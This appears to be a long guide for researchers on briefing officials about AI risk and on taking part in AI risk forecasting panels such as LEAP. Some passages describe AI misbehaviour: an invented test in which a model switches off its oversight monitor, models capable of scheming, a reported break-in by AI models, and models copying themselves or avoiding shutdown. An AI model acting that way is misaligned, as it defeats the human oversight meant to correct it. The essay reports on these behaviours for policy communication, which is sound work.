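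She estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. They liked being able to ask "silly questions". One in three later supported ControlAI's public statement, which mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

Her later article, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports a total of 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians themselves. She now tells people earlier in the meeting what they could do, and spends more time getting to know them. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, gives a total of 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

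lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 British supporters and more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. The article puts the share of previously uncommitted politicians who signed after a meeting at about 48.5%. That share of 160 meetings would be about 78 people, so dozens of the 125 probably signed without a briefing having persuaded them. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and declares the conflict of interest. The signatures themselves are public, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported in December 2025 that the campaign had more than 100 parliamentary backers.

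Both accounts are useful for learning what people asked and which materials helped, but they are weaker evidence that the meetings worked. Neither includes how many emails it took to get the meetings, and the people who accepted were presumably more curious about AI than those who didn't. Orpheus also went to Washington when many staff were desperate to learn about AI and few offices had settled on a position.

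Neither author was acting as an academic. García Martínez briefed lawmakers as part of her job, and she was asking for signatures. ControlAI says that Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety scientist at the Quebec institute Mila, briefed 34 lawmakers in Canada in February 2026 alone. Someone with a few hours a month could not match that pace, but his background suggests that technical researchers can do this work.

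### Finding out what the official must decide

Orpheus usually opened by asking whether the staffer had questions or would like to hear about his work. Most asked him to start, so he introduced himself, described his ideas and paused. In some of his best meetings, he learned what the office was already doing on AI. A researcher can learn this sooner by asking narrower questions, such as what the staffer is working on that involves AI, when it has to be finished, who signs it off, and whether anyone has ruled anything out.

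Some of this is public. García Martínez reads parliamentarians' past contributions in Hansard, the official record of debates, before she meets them. Civil servants have less on the public record, so the researcher will have to ask.

*Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is a rare full transcript of such a conversation. Shortly before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Chahal, a company researcher rather than an academic, interviewed Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, for a study of how officials in seven countries saw AI risk. Chahal had sent written questions beforehand and used the call to follow up on the answers. They discussed pauses in AI development, definitions of general intelligence and a possible international body. Tang explained only near the end that Taiwan was concentrating on election meddling because it would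 vote in January. That would have been the most useful fact in the conversation for somebody hoping to give advice, and a question about deadlines might have brought it out earlier.

Tang began by asking how much time Chahal had. Researchers should ask officials the same thing, because a 45-minute plan works badly if the official has to leave after 15. They should also agree at the start on what each person may repeat. Late in the call, Chahal said the study might never be made public, partly for confidentiality reasons. Tang replied that the ministry would publish a transcript of the call after ten days of joint editing. Few officials are this open, but a researcher would want to know about such plans before speculating about an AI company.

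### Stating the risk and the strength of the evidence

When García Martínez raises the risk that AI could cause human extinction, she cites the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing this risk a global priority, and hands over the list of signatories. She advises against opening with the claim alone, because she is a policy adviser and the listener has no reason to take her word for it. Orpheus used the same statement after the Center for AI Safety published it partway through his trip.

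The list gets attention, but it shows only that many experts are worried. An academic can add to this by explaining what kind of evidence there is for each danger. Some dangers have already occurred outside the laboratory, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Others have appeared only in tests. The title of a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, which García Martínez recommends, describes advanced models as "capable of" scheming. This is a claim about what they can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. Extinction is a prediction supported by arguments and some test results, but no past case can show how likely it is. An official who hears about all of these together may assume that the evidence for each is equally strong.

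A researcher also needs to separate findings from her own judgement, most simply by saying which is which. ControlAI states that superintelligent systems "would compromise" national and global security. A campaign can put it that way, but an academic should say that she expects this and that some of her colleagues don't. If the official asks for a probability, she can offer one as a personal estimate.

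In her later article, García Martínez similarly distinguishes confidence from competence. She thinks parliamentarians distrust people who merely sound sure, because so many of their visitors do. She recommends that researchers say how certain they are of each claim and admit when a question falls outside their expertise.

Caution about evidence is no reason for a researcher to hide her main concern. Orpheus regretted playing down loss of control. Staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed one. The Australian officials who disliked researchers arriving "with guns blazing" might not have signed it. A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to explain the evidence first, then say plainly what worries her most and how sure she is.

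### A two-minute answer

Suppose a civil servant who is drafting guidance for companies asks a researcher whether AI models really switch off their own monitoring. The researcher has just finished a study of this. The study and its numbers are invented here, but the summary reads like many real ones:

> In 200 simulated agentic episodes, the model disabled an accessible oversight process in 12.0% of cases (95% CI 8.2–17.2). The rate was 3.0% (95% CI 1.4–6.4) when this was explicitly prohibited.

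"Agentic" means that the model carries out a task by itself over many steps. "CI" stands for confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw in a limited number of trials. She might say:

> "In our tests, an AI model sometimes turned off the program monitoring it. We gave one model 200 simulated office jobs in which the monitor got in the way of the work and the model was able to turn it off. It did so in 24 of them, or about one in eight. With only 200 runs, the true rate for this test is probably between 8 and 17 per cent. When we added a line telling the model to leave the monitor alone, it still turned it off 6 times in 200, so a clear instruction helps a lot but isn't enough. I can't tell you how often this happens in real offices, because we tested one model and designed the jobs to bring this out. I also can't tell you why it happens. Turning off the monitor may just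 be the quickest way to finish the job, so you don't have to believe the model is conscious or means any harm. This next part is my opinion, and some people in my field would disagree. I don't think companies should rely on a monitor that the model can turn off. Your guidance could ask them to run it somewhere the model can't reach. I don't know what that would cost, so it would be worth asking someone who runs these systems. If you need one sentence for the minister, I'd say that in one laboratory test an AI model turned off its monitoring about one time in eight, and nobody knows yet how often that happens in ordinary use."

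This is about 260 words, or two minutes at an unhurried pace. The statistical range gets one sentence because it is the smaller part of the uncertainty. Running the same test 10,000 times would narrow the range, but we would learn nothing about real offices. The range would also be too narrow if the 200 jobs were really 20 situations repeated ten times each.

The official will probably repeat only the last sentence, so it has to include the main caveat. Without "in one laboratory test" and the final clause, it would mean that AI models switch off their monitoring 12% of the time, which the study did not find. The sentence leaves out the second experiment. If the guidance were about how companies should word their instructions, it would be better to lead with the fall from 24 cases to 6.

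Caveats can be preserved when advice is passed up to senior politicians. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the country's AI Security Institute believes, "though is not certain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The report doesn't include the institute's wording to him, but the caveat he gave was short enough to fit in the same sentence as the warning.

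### Answering the usual doubts

Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio share the concern, that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about it, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but sincere people can still be wrong. An academic might also point out which evidence comes from researchers the companies don't pay.

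Others were unimpressed by the technology. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". In these conversations, García Martínez found concrete examples of worrying behaviour more helpful than general talk about progress, and the incidents of 2026 have given researchers more examples to use. It helps to choose one related to the official's work. A staffer on a health committee may care more about a model that gives dangerous laboratory advice than about one that breaks into a website.

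One parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Few people would say yes, so the question keeps the conversation going, but it can feel like a trap. It may be more productive to ask what a board would need to know and who inside the company would tell it.

She also met defeatism from people who asked how governments could manage something as powerful as advanced AI if they can't get suicide videos off the internet. She replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. That explains the urgency but doesn't address the doubt about whether governments can act at all. To answer that, a researcher needs an example of something the official's own department could realistically do.

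ControlAI often compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. Most officials will accept that strict standards are right for these industries. It is harder to show that AI is comparable, because engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, while researchers have no agreed test for whether a general-purpose AI system is safe. The comparison is therefore a better argument for developing such tests than for any particular rule. García Martínez also warns that discussing bridges can take up the whole meeting.

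Congressional staff often raised competition with China, a subject on which a computer scientist may know little more than they do. She can say so and suggest someone else to ask. Orpheus later advised people briefing American officials to argue from American interests, since officials will judge any international agreement by those interests. That is fair advice on what to emphasise, but the researcher shouldn't claim a benefit to the US that she doesn't believe in.

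### Agreeing a next step and following up

Halfway through one of García Martínez's explanations, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Nobody in these conversations can regulate AI alone, so the researcher should suggest a next step that the other person has the power to take. A civil servant can send over a paragraph of draft guidance for comment. A legislator's aide can put a question into the notes for a hearing, and a member of parliament can ask it in a debate.

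Congressional staff often wanted a draft bill, and Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has now shared one with offices of both parties. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, but Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time. An academic who drafts legislation starts to look like a lobbyist. She can instead offer a page on a technical point that a bill would have to get right, such as how to define the systems it covers.

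An introduction is another small thing to ask for. When Chahal asked whom else to speak to, Tang named 11 experts and explained how to contact all of them at once.

The follow-up should arrive within a day or so, while the official still remembers the conversation. It only needs to include what the researcher promised, answers to any questions she couldn't handle at the time, and a correction if she got something wrong. Orpheus wrote to everyone when his centre's response was ready, and sent personal messages after especially good meetings. García Martínez takes notes to remember the questions, but learned to do it discreetly after her frantic writing made a parliamentarian uneasy.

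Orpheus and García Martínez distrust compliments, because staff and politicians are polite and won't tell a visitor that she wasted their time. Both authors pay more attention to what people do afterwards. In a minority of cases, staff sent Orpheus further questions, showed him drafts or introduced him to colleagues, and he believes these cases produced most of the effect.

The same politeness is a reason to be careful with García Martínez's advice to follow up "relentlessly". She says nobody has been angry with her and some have thanked her, but annoyed people may have stayed silent. A campaigner can accept that risk more easily than an academic who hopes to work with the same small team for ten years. It seems sensible to send at most two friendly reminders and then wait until there is something new to say, although no study has tested any such limit.

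### Briefing a small group

Some of these conversations happen at organised events. In *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (2026), Wymes describes how a University of Oxford team briefed British parliamentarians and their staff on AI. The charity Sense about Science ran the event in a room near Westminster Hall, where visitors could stop at any of six "pods" to talk to researchers. The event had a timetable, but the discussions were informal.

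The Oxford team had spent months on a script of under five minutes. In it they warned that AI companies or their governments could cut Britain off from the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. They proposed national control of the computing behind critical services and a joint project with countries such as Canada and Japan.

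Few conversations followed the script. Visitors ranged from people who knew the subject in detail to people hearing of it for the first time. One wanted to discuss national security, another skills or economic growth. People arrived late or unannounced, and two of the team ended up in a café when a briefing moved online at short notice. Wymes was glad to have brought researchers with different specialities, who could take over from one another as the subject changed.

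Preparation still helped, because someone who has reduced a finding to five minutes can more easily cut it to one. But a group is harder to brief than one person, because an explanation that suits a beginner may bore an expert. The researcher can ask each visitor what brought them over before deciding where to start. Many conversations ended with an exchange of contact details, though Wymes, who manages the Oxford programme, gives no figures for how many led to anything more. Wymes's account is still the nearest thing to an academic counterpart of the two non-profit accounts.

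### Becoming a sounding board

After a few useful exchanges, an official may start phoning the researcher for a quick opinion on something she has just heard. *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research* (Guerrero-Torres, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies that recorded policymakers' views of working with researchers. Practical, expert advice from researchers came up 14 times as something that helped, more often than any other factor to do with individuals. This advice included checking other people's claims, putting evidence in context and answering questions where no good research existed.

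One policymaker described phoning a researcher to say, "I've just been told all this stuff, what do you think?" The researcher might say it sounded about right, or "Be careful". A call about AI could be just as short. For example, a company might tell an official that its new model has passed every safety test. The official calls a researcher, who asks which tests, who ran them and whether the version tested is the one going on sale. The official can then put those questions to the company, and the researcher hasn't had to guess whether the model is safe.

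Officials can find this kind of help hard to arrange. In a tip sheet for civil servants, the UK Young Academy, a network of early-career professionals, assures them that most academics will gladly take a 30-minute call. It also warns that academics "can talk for ages" and tells officials to ask for something specific, such as the pros and cons of one method. Officials will find it easier to phone a researcher again if she answers the question in her first sentence.

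In the studies that Guerrero-Torres and colleagues reviewed, trust grew through repeated contact and prompt, respectful replies. Policymakers also valued researchers who understood the constraints of policy work. They complained about researchers who engaged only occasionally or stopped making contact once they had funding. Some policymakers were never told the findings or received no credit for their part in the research. A researcher can avoid most of this by sending a short message every few months when she has something relevant to share, including results that go against her earlier advice.

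The role has its dangers. Some policymakers described researchers as "safety nets" for justifying policy, and a heading in the British tip sheet suggests getting academics to support one's point. Both come close to the symbolic use of research. A quick answer by phone also has not been peer reviewed and may be the only opinion the official hears, so the researcher should mention any serious disagreement in her field. If the official plans to quote her, she can ask for an hour to check her answer.

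Guerrero-Torres and colleagues counted how often the studies mentioned each factor, which doesn't show how much it matters, and they did not assess the studies' quality. All the studies concerned health and covered policymakers who had taken an active part in research, so they probably overstate how much the average official wants informal contact with researchers. Formal arrangements such as partnerships and secondments came up even more often, 18 times, and the review recommends relying less on personal ties. The review offers good evidence that officials appreciate a sounding board, but it did not examine whether having one improves their decisions.

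### How conversations go wrong

Officials often don't notice overclaiming during a meeting, because a dramatic claim can make the discussion lively. They find out when they check with another expert, or when a minister repeats the claim and an opponent refutes it. The official may then stop calling without saying why. A researcher who realises that she overclaimed should send the official a corrected sentence at once. This is embarrassing, but it gives the official a reason to believe her next time.

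Jargon is easier to catch, because the official stops asking questions or asks one that shows she stopped following several minutes ago. García Martínez says "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" confuse people. She also watches for people taking notes, which she takes as a sign of interest. A better check is to ask how the official would explain the point to her boss. Plain language isn't enough, however. In the health studies, complex language and long reports came up as a barrier only three times, while researchers' poor understanding of policymaking and of how to work with policymakers came up 21 times.

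That poor grasp leads to requests the official can't grant. She may respond warmly and vaguely, as many staffers did when they told Orpheus they were glad somebody else was thinking about extinction. If she says something is "above my level" or "a matter for ministers", the researcher should ask what would help the person who decides. The answer is often a paragraph for a briefing.

Advice that arrives after the decision usually has little effect. Mismatched timetables came up six times in the health review, and some policymakers felt that research was a waste of time because the findings came too late to use. A researcher who knows the deadline can send an answer before it, marked as rough, and the full analysis later. If she has missed it, she can ask when the department will review the policy, or offer to help put it into practice. The monitoring guidance in the example above, for instance,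 would still need someone to work out how companies should test their monitors.

Contacts also move on, and the first sign may be a bounced email or a new official who has never heard of the researcher and has different priorities. Turnover in government came up nine times in the health studies, which describe work slowing while people rebuilt relationships. It helps to get to know a second person in the team early, and to keep a one-page summary of the researcher's advice that a departing official can leave for her successor. The departing official may still want to talk, and if her next job also involves AI, the researcher has a contact in a second department.

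## Contributing to forecasts of AI risk

Forecasting organisations score each answer once the outcome is known, whereas an official who phones a researcher for a quick opinion rarely checks years later whether it was right. For AI, the fullest record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock and runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters. Most of the evidence in this section is the institute's account of its own projects. The institute publishes its participants' badly wrong forecasts, which is a reason to trust it, though outsiders have challenged some of its wording and conclusions.

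### What a researcher can do

Researchers contribute most regularly by serving on an expert panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the institute's main panel, LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Each month, panelists answer five or six questions with numbers and explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Experts who complete a year of surveys earn $2,000, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

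The institute chose most of the people it invited, but those invitees could recommend others. A newcomer who didn't fit one of the institute's categories needed more than 1,000 academic citations, or 300 for a doctoral student or postgraduate researcher. A junior academic who wants to join could ask a colleague on the panel whether recommendations are still open.

Suggesting a question takes less time. The institute takes ideas from academic papers, policy reports, its academic advisers and panelists, and through an online form mentioned at the end of its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Criticising a draft question can be just as useful, because a specialist may see at once that two experts would read it differently.

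Researchers can also supply data and explain how a technical advance might lead to harm. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had noted that the test was hard but hadn't extended the existing trend. Others overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores. Someone who worked on such tests might have corrected both mistakes in a short comment.

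Finally, a researcher can argue with forecasters who disagree with her. Many of them will be superforecasters, generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The 60 on LEAP placed in the top 2% of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies, or earned the title later from the company Good Judgment, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened. An AI researcher can explain why the past might be a poor guide in a particular case, and may learn that her reasons are weaker than she thought.

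### Turning a worry into a question

The worry that AI could cause a disaster is reasonable but too vague to score as a forecast. In May and June 2026, the institute asked LEAP panelists a more precise question, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

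Even this needs resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether the event has happened. Here is an invented version with a nearer deadline:

> Before 1 January 2031, will a single event in which an AI system plays a decisive part kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage?

The rules might be as follows.

- "One event" means a single accident or attack, or several that start within seven days and share a cause. Otherwise someone could add up a year of car crashes.
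- The AI system played a decisive part if an official investigation finds that the harm would probably have stayed below the threshold without it. An attacker who asked a chatbot for something in any library book would not count.
- Only deaths within 90 days count. Damage covers repairs and lost output in 2026 dollars, but not falls in share prices.
- Deaths from weapons that worked as their operators intended do not count.
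- If no official investigation has reported by the end of 2032, three experts named in advance decide by majority.

Each rule changes what the forecast measures. LEAP panelists thought military systems were among the likelier sources of such an event, after critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. Excluding weapons would therefore lower the forecast, so it would not be directly comparable with the panel's 62%.

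Small differences in a question's wording can determine which events count. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. An official who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all would have needed a different question.

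Critics found a more serious problem in LEAP's first survey. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each one. Its report then presented the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as the chance that this scenario would come true. The 23% was a predicted share of panelists, not a probability. If every panelist were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the fastest scenario, the average would be 23%, but the chance of most of them choosing it would be close to zero. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised the wording after readers pointed out the error, which they could do without being on the panel.

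### The Brier score

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. The forecasts below are invented.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a certain hacking test this year? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
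| Will a certain AI bill become law by June? | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Will a certain company delay a model over safety? | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.94 divided by 3, or about 0.31. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better, even though this forecaster was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions. Her average was worse because she was confidently wrong on the last question. If she had said 30% there instead of 10%, her average would have been about 0.21.

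The score also rewards honesty. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. If she says 100%, it rises to 0.30, which is worse. No other answer gives her a better expected score than the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on such rules.

Some results now appear on the Brier Index, an easier-to-read scale that the institute introduced in March 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the scale as running from 0 to 100%, where always giving coin-flip odds scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Switching to this scale doesn't change the ranking of forecasters.

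### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that a named policy or event occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel puts the chance of a serious AI accident by 2035 at 8% if companies don't adopt a certain safeguard and at 5% if they do. Both forecasts could be exactly right even if the safeguard did nothing, but an official may wrongly conclude from them that it prevents three accidents in every hundred possible futures.

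Suppose companies are either careful or careless. The risk is 4% if they are careful and 9% if they are careless, and the safeguard doesn't change it. But careful companies are more likely to adopt the safeguard, so the chance that companies are careful is 80% if we learn that they adopted it and 20% if we learn that they didn't.

- With the safeguard: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%
- Without it: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 9% = 8%

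The whole difference arises because adoption is evidence about the companies. The opposite bias is also possible. If governments impose the safeguard only after near misses, it will tend to appear in dangerous futures, and the forecasts may not show a real benefit.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to explain the same problem. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a weak economy after its victory doesn't mean that its policies would cause one. The article suggests asking about more combinations of circumstances. In the safeguard example, the panel could forecast the risk for careful and careless companies separately, with and without the safeguard. It would answer 4% for careful companies and 9% for careless ones in both cases, and the apparent benefit would disappear. An academic can contribute a lot here by naming the circumstances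 that matter, though real cases have many and any list will miss some.

Scoring the forecasts is also difficult because companies will either adopt the safeguard or not, so one of the two can never be tested.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, one of the institute's surveys, defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly five-fold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelve-fold. Speed may not explain the whole increase, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer military rivalry or weaker regulation.

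### The 2022 tournament

The institute's first big project on these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

Specialists in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, the figures were 20% and 9%. On extinction from AI, neither group persuaded the other to change its estimate much. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, so these figures are useful mainly as a record of what informed people thought at that time.

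The design addressed a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had described earlier that year in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Ordinary tournaments reward people once the answer is known, but a prize awarded in 2100 comes too late to motivate forecasters, and few short-term events are good proxies for extinction risk. Karger and colleagues proposed also rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say, which gives them a reason to think hard about a question that won't be resolved in time. This may also reward conventional opinion, even when it is wrong.

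### The structured debate

To find out why people disagreed so much, the institute later organised a longer exercise with 22 participants, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years.

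Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, reading each other's arguments and looking for "cruxes", nearer-term events whose outcomes would change their minds. One candidate was an independent evaluator finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance by 2030. Based on participants' own expectations, even the best crux the institute found would have narrowed the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

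By the end the two sides seemed to understand each other well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They disagreed partly about timing. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, worried participants put the probability at 40% and sceptics at 30%, so even the sceptics did not think AI was safe. The institute chose only 22 people, and chose them for their opposing views, so their estimates don't represent AI researchers as a whole.

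An academic who takes part in a similar forecasting exercise will probably change few minds, but she may help both sides find out exactly where they disagree. They might disagree about whether governments will respond well to a warning, for example, rather than about whether models will become more capable.

### The expert panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute planned to run it for at least three years. By that November, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute can survey the same people again to see whether they have changed their minds.

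Murphy and colleagues also tried to check whether the experts who took part were unusual. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people targeted. Staff of leading AI companies were under-represented, at 8% instead of 18%. They gave some answers more weight than others to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. That is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured.

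The survey of April and May 2026 was about artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

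The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Someone who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050. For that person, the chance would pass 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

The panel's superforecasters are no longer clearly less worried than its experts, as their answer on AI disasters shows. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers and are a different group from the specialists in the 2022 tournament, so this doesn't mean that the superforecasters now agree with those specialists.

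### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, as the institute acknowledges. In late 2025 it asked LEAP panelists about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

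Forecasts from the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Participants predicted how well AI would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved, and superforecasters did worse. In a separate study of AI and epidemics, most of the biosecurity experts did not expect AI to cross a critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

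The 2026 survey on AGI provided an even quicker example. Panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR, which runs the test, added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had happened before the survey closed.

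Some forecasts were about right or too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI also found that forecasts for that year were mostly close, except on Cybench. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament, which covered AI and other risks, so these results give neither group grounds to dismiss the other.

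Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for forecasters' misses on AI without choosing between them. The first is that forecasters usually do well by starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, but this may work badly when a technology improves quickly. The second is that AI abilities tend to improve together, so what look like many errors may be one error counted many times. The second is a good reason not to count benchmarks as independent. But forecasters kept making the same mistake after earlier results had exposed it, so the first probably explains at least part of the problem.

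### Benchmarks and catastrophes

LEAP's designers hope to learn whether people who make accurate short-term forecasts tend to hold particular long-term beliefs. The answer would be useful, but it would fall far short of showing that the people who predicted benchmarks best also give trustworthy estimates of catastrophe.

Brier scores barely distinguish between forecasts of an unlikely event if it doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe this decade a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If there is no catastrophe, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is too small to judge either forecaster by, even though one thinks the danger is ten times greater. Benchmark forecasts can be tested every few months as new results arrive, which can show that a forecaster is consistently too cautious.

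To predict benchmark results, a forecaster needs to know how quickly models are improving, but to predict a catastrophe she also has to judge who will have access to them, what those people will want, whether safeguards will hold, and how governments will react to the first signs of trouble. The structured debate shows how much depends on these other judgements. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, yet the two groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed 250-fold.

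Underestimating progress may nevertheless mean underestimating risk. LEAP's median expert thinks rapid progress would go with about five times as much catastrophic risk by 2100 as slow progress, so anyone who now expects faster progress has some reason to raise their risk estimate. But the estimates in the debate differ by much more than a factor of five, even allowing for different definitions of catastrophe, so better forecasts of capability would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

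The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (republished in AI as Normal Technology, October 2026) that a probability of extinction from AI is a guess that looks like a measurement, because no validated method produces it. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom needs reasons it can explain to them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

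Defenders of these estimates reply that policymakers already rely on some guess about the risk, and that an explicit number lets others challenge it. Both points are sound. A researcher can give a probability of extinction if a panel asks for one, but her explanation is likely to be more useful than the figure. She can put more trust in forecasts of events with a track record.

### Panels and open platforms

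LEAP is by invitation only, but platforms such as Metaculus let anyone forecast, and they rank participants by their results. Metaculus's prize tournaments pay people more if they are accurate and if they forecast more often, which suits enthusiasts with plenty of time better than academics with a few hours a month. Academics can still help with questions in their field by pointing out cases that the resolution criteria miss or by posting links to data that other forecasters haven't seen.

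She would now also be competing with machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. In a separate contest that summer, Metaculus's ten professional forecasters finished only slightly ahead of a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the difference could easily be due to chance.

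Whether AI forecasts as well as the best humans is still disputed. The institute announced in 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since superforecasters are its business, but the comparison's reliance on two-year-old human forecasts is a real weakness.

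If software can produce a decent probability for an ordinary question in minutes, an academic's estimate won't add much. Her knowledge matters more where the software is weaker or less tested. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists can also help write the scenarios these questions need. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI began to speed up AI research. In a group that small, one participant who knows how AI laboratories work can make a noticeable difference.

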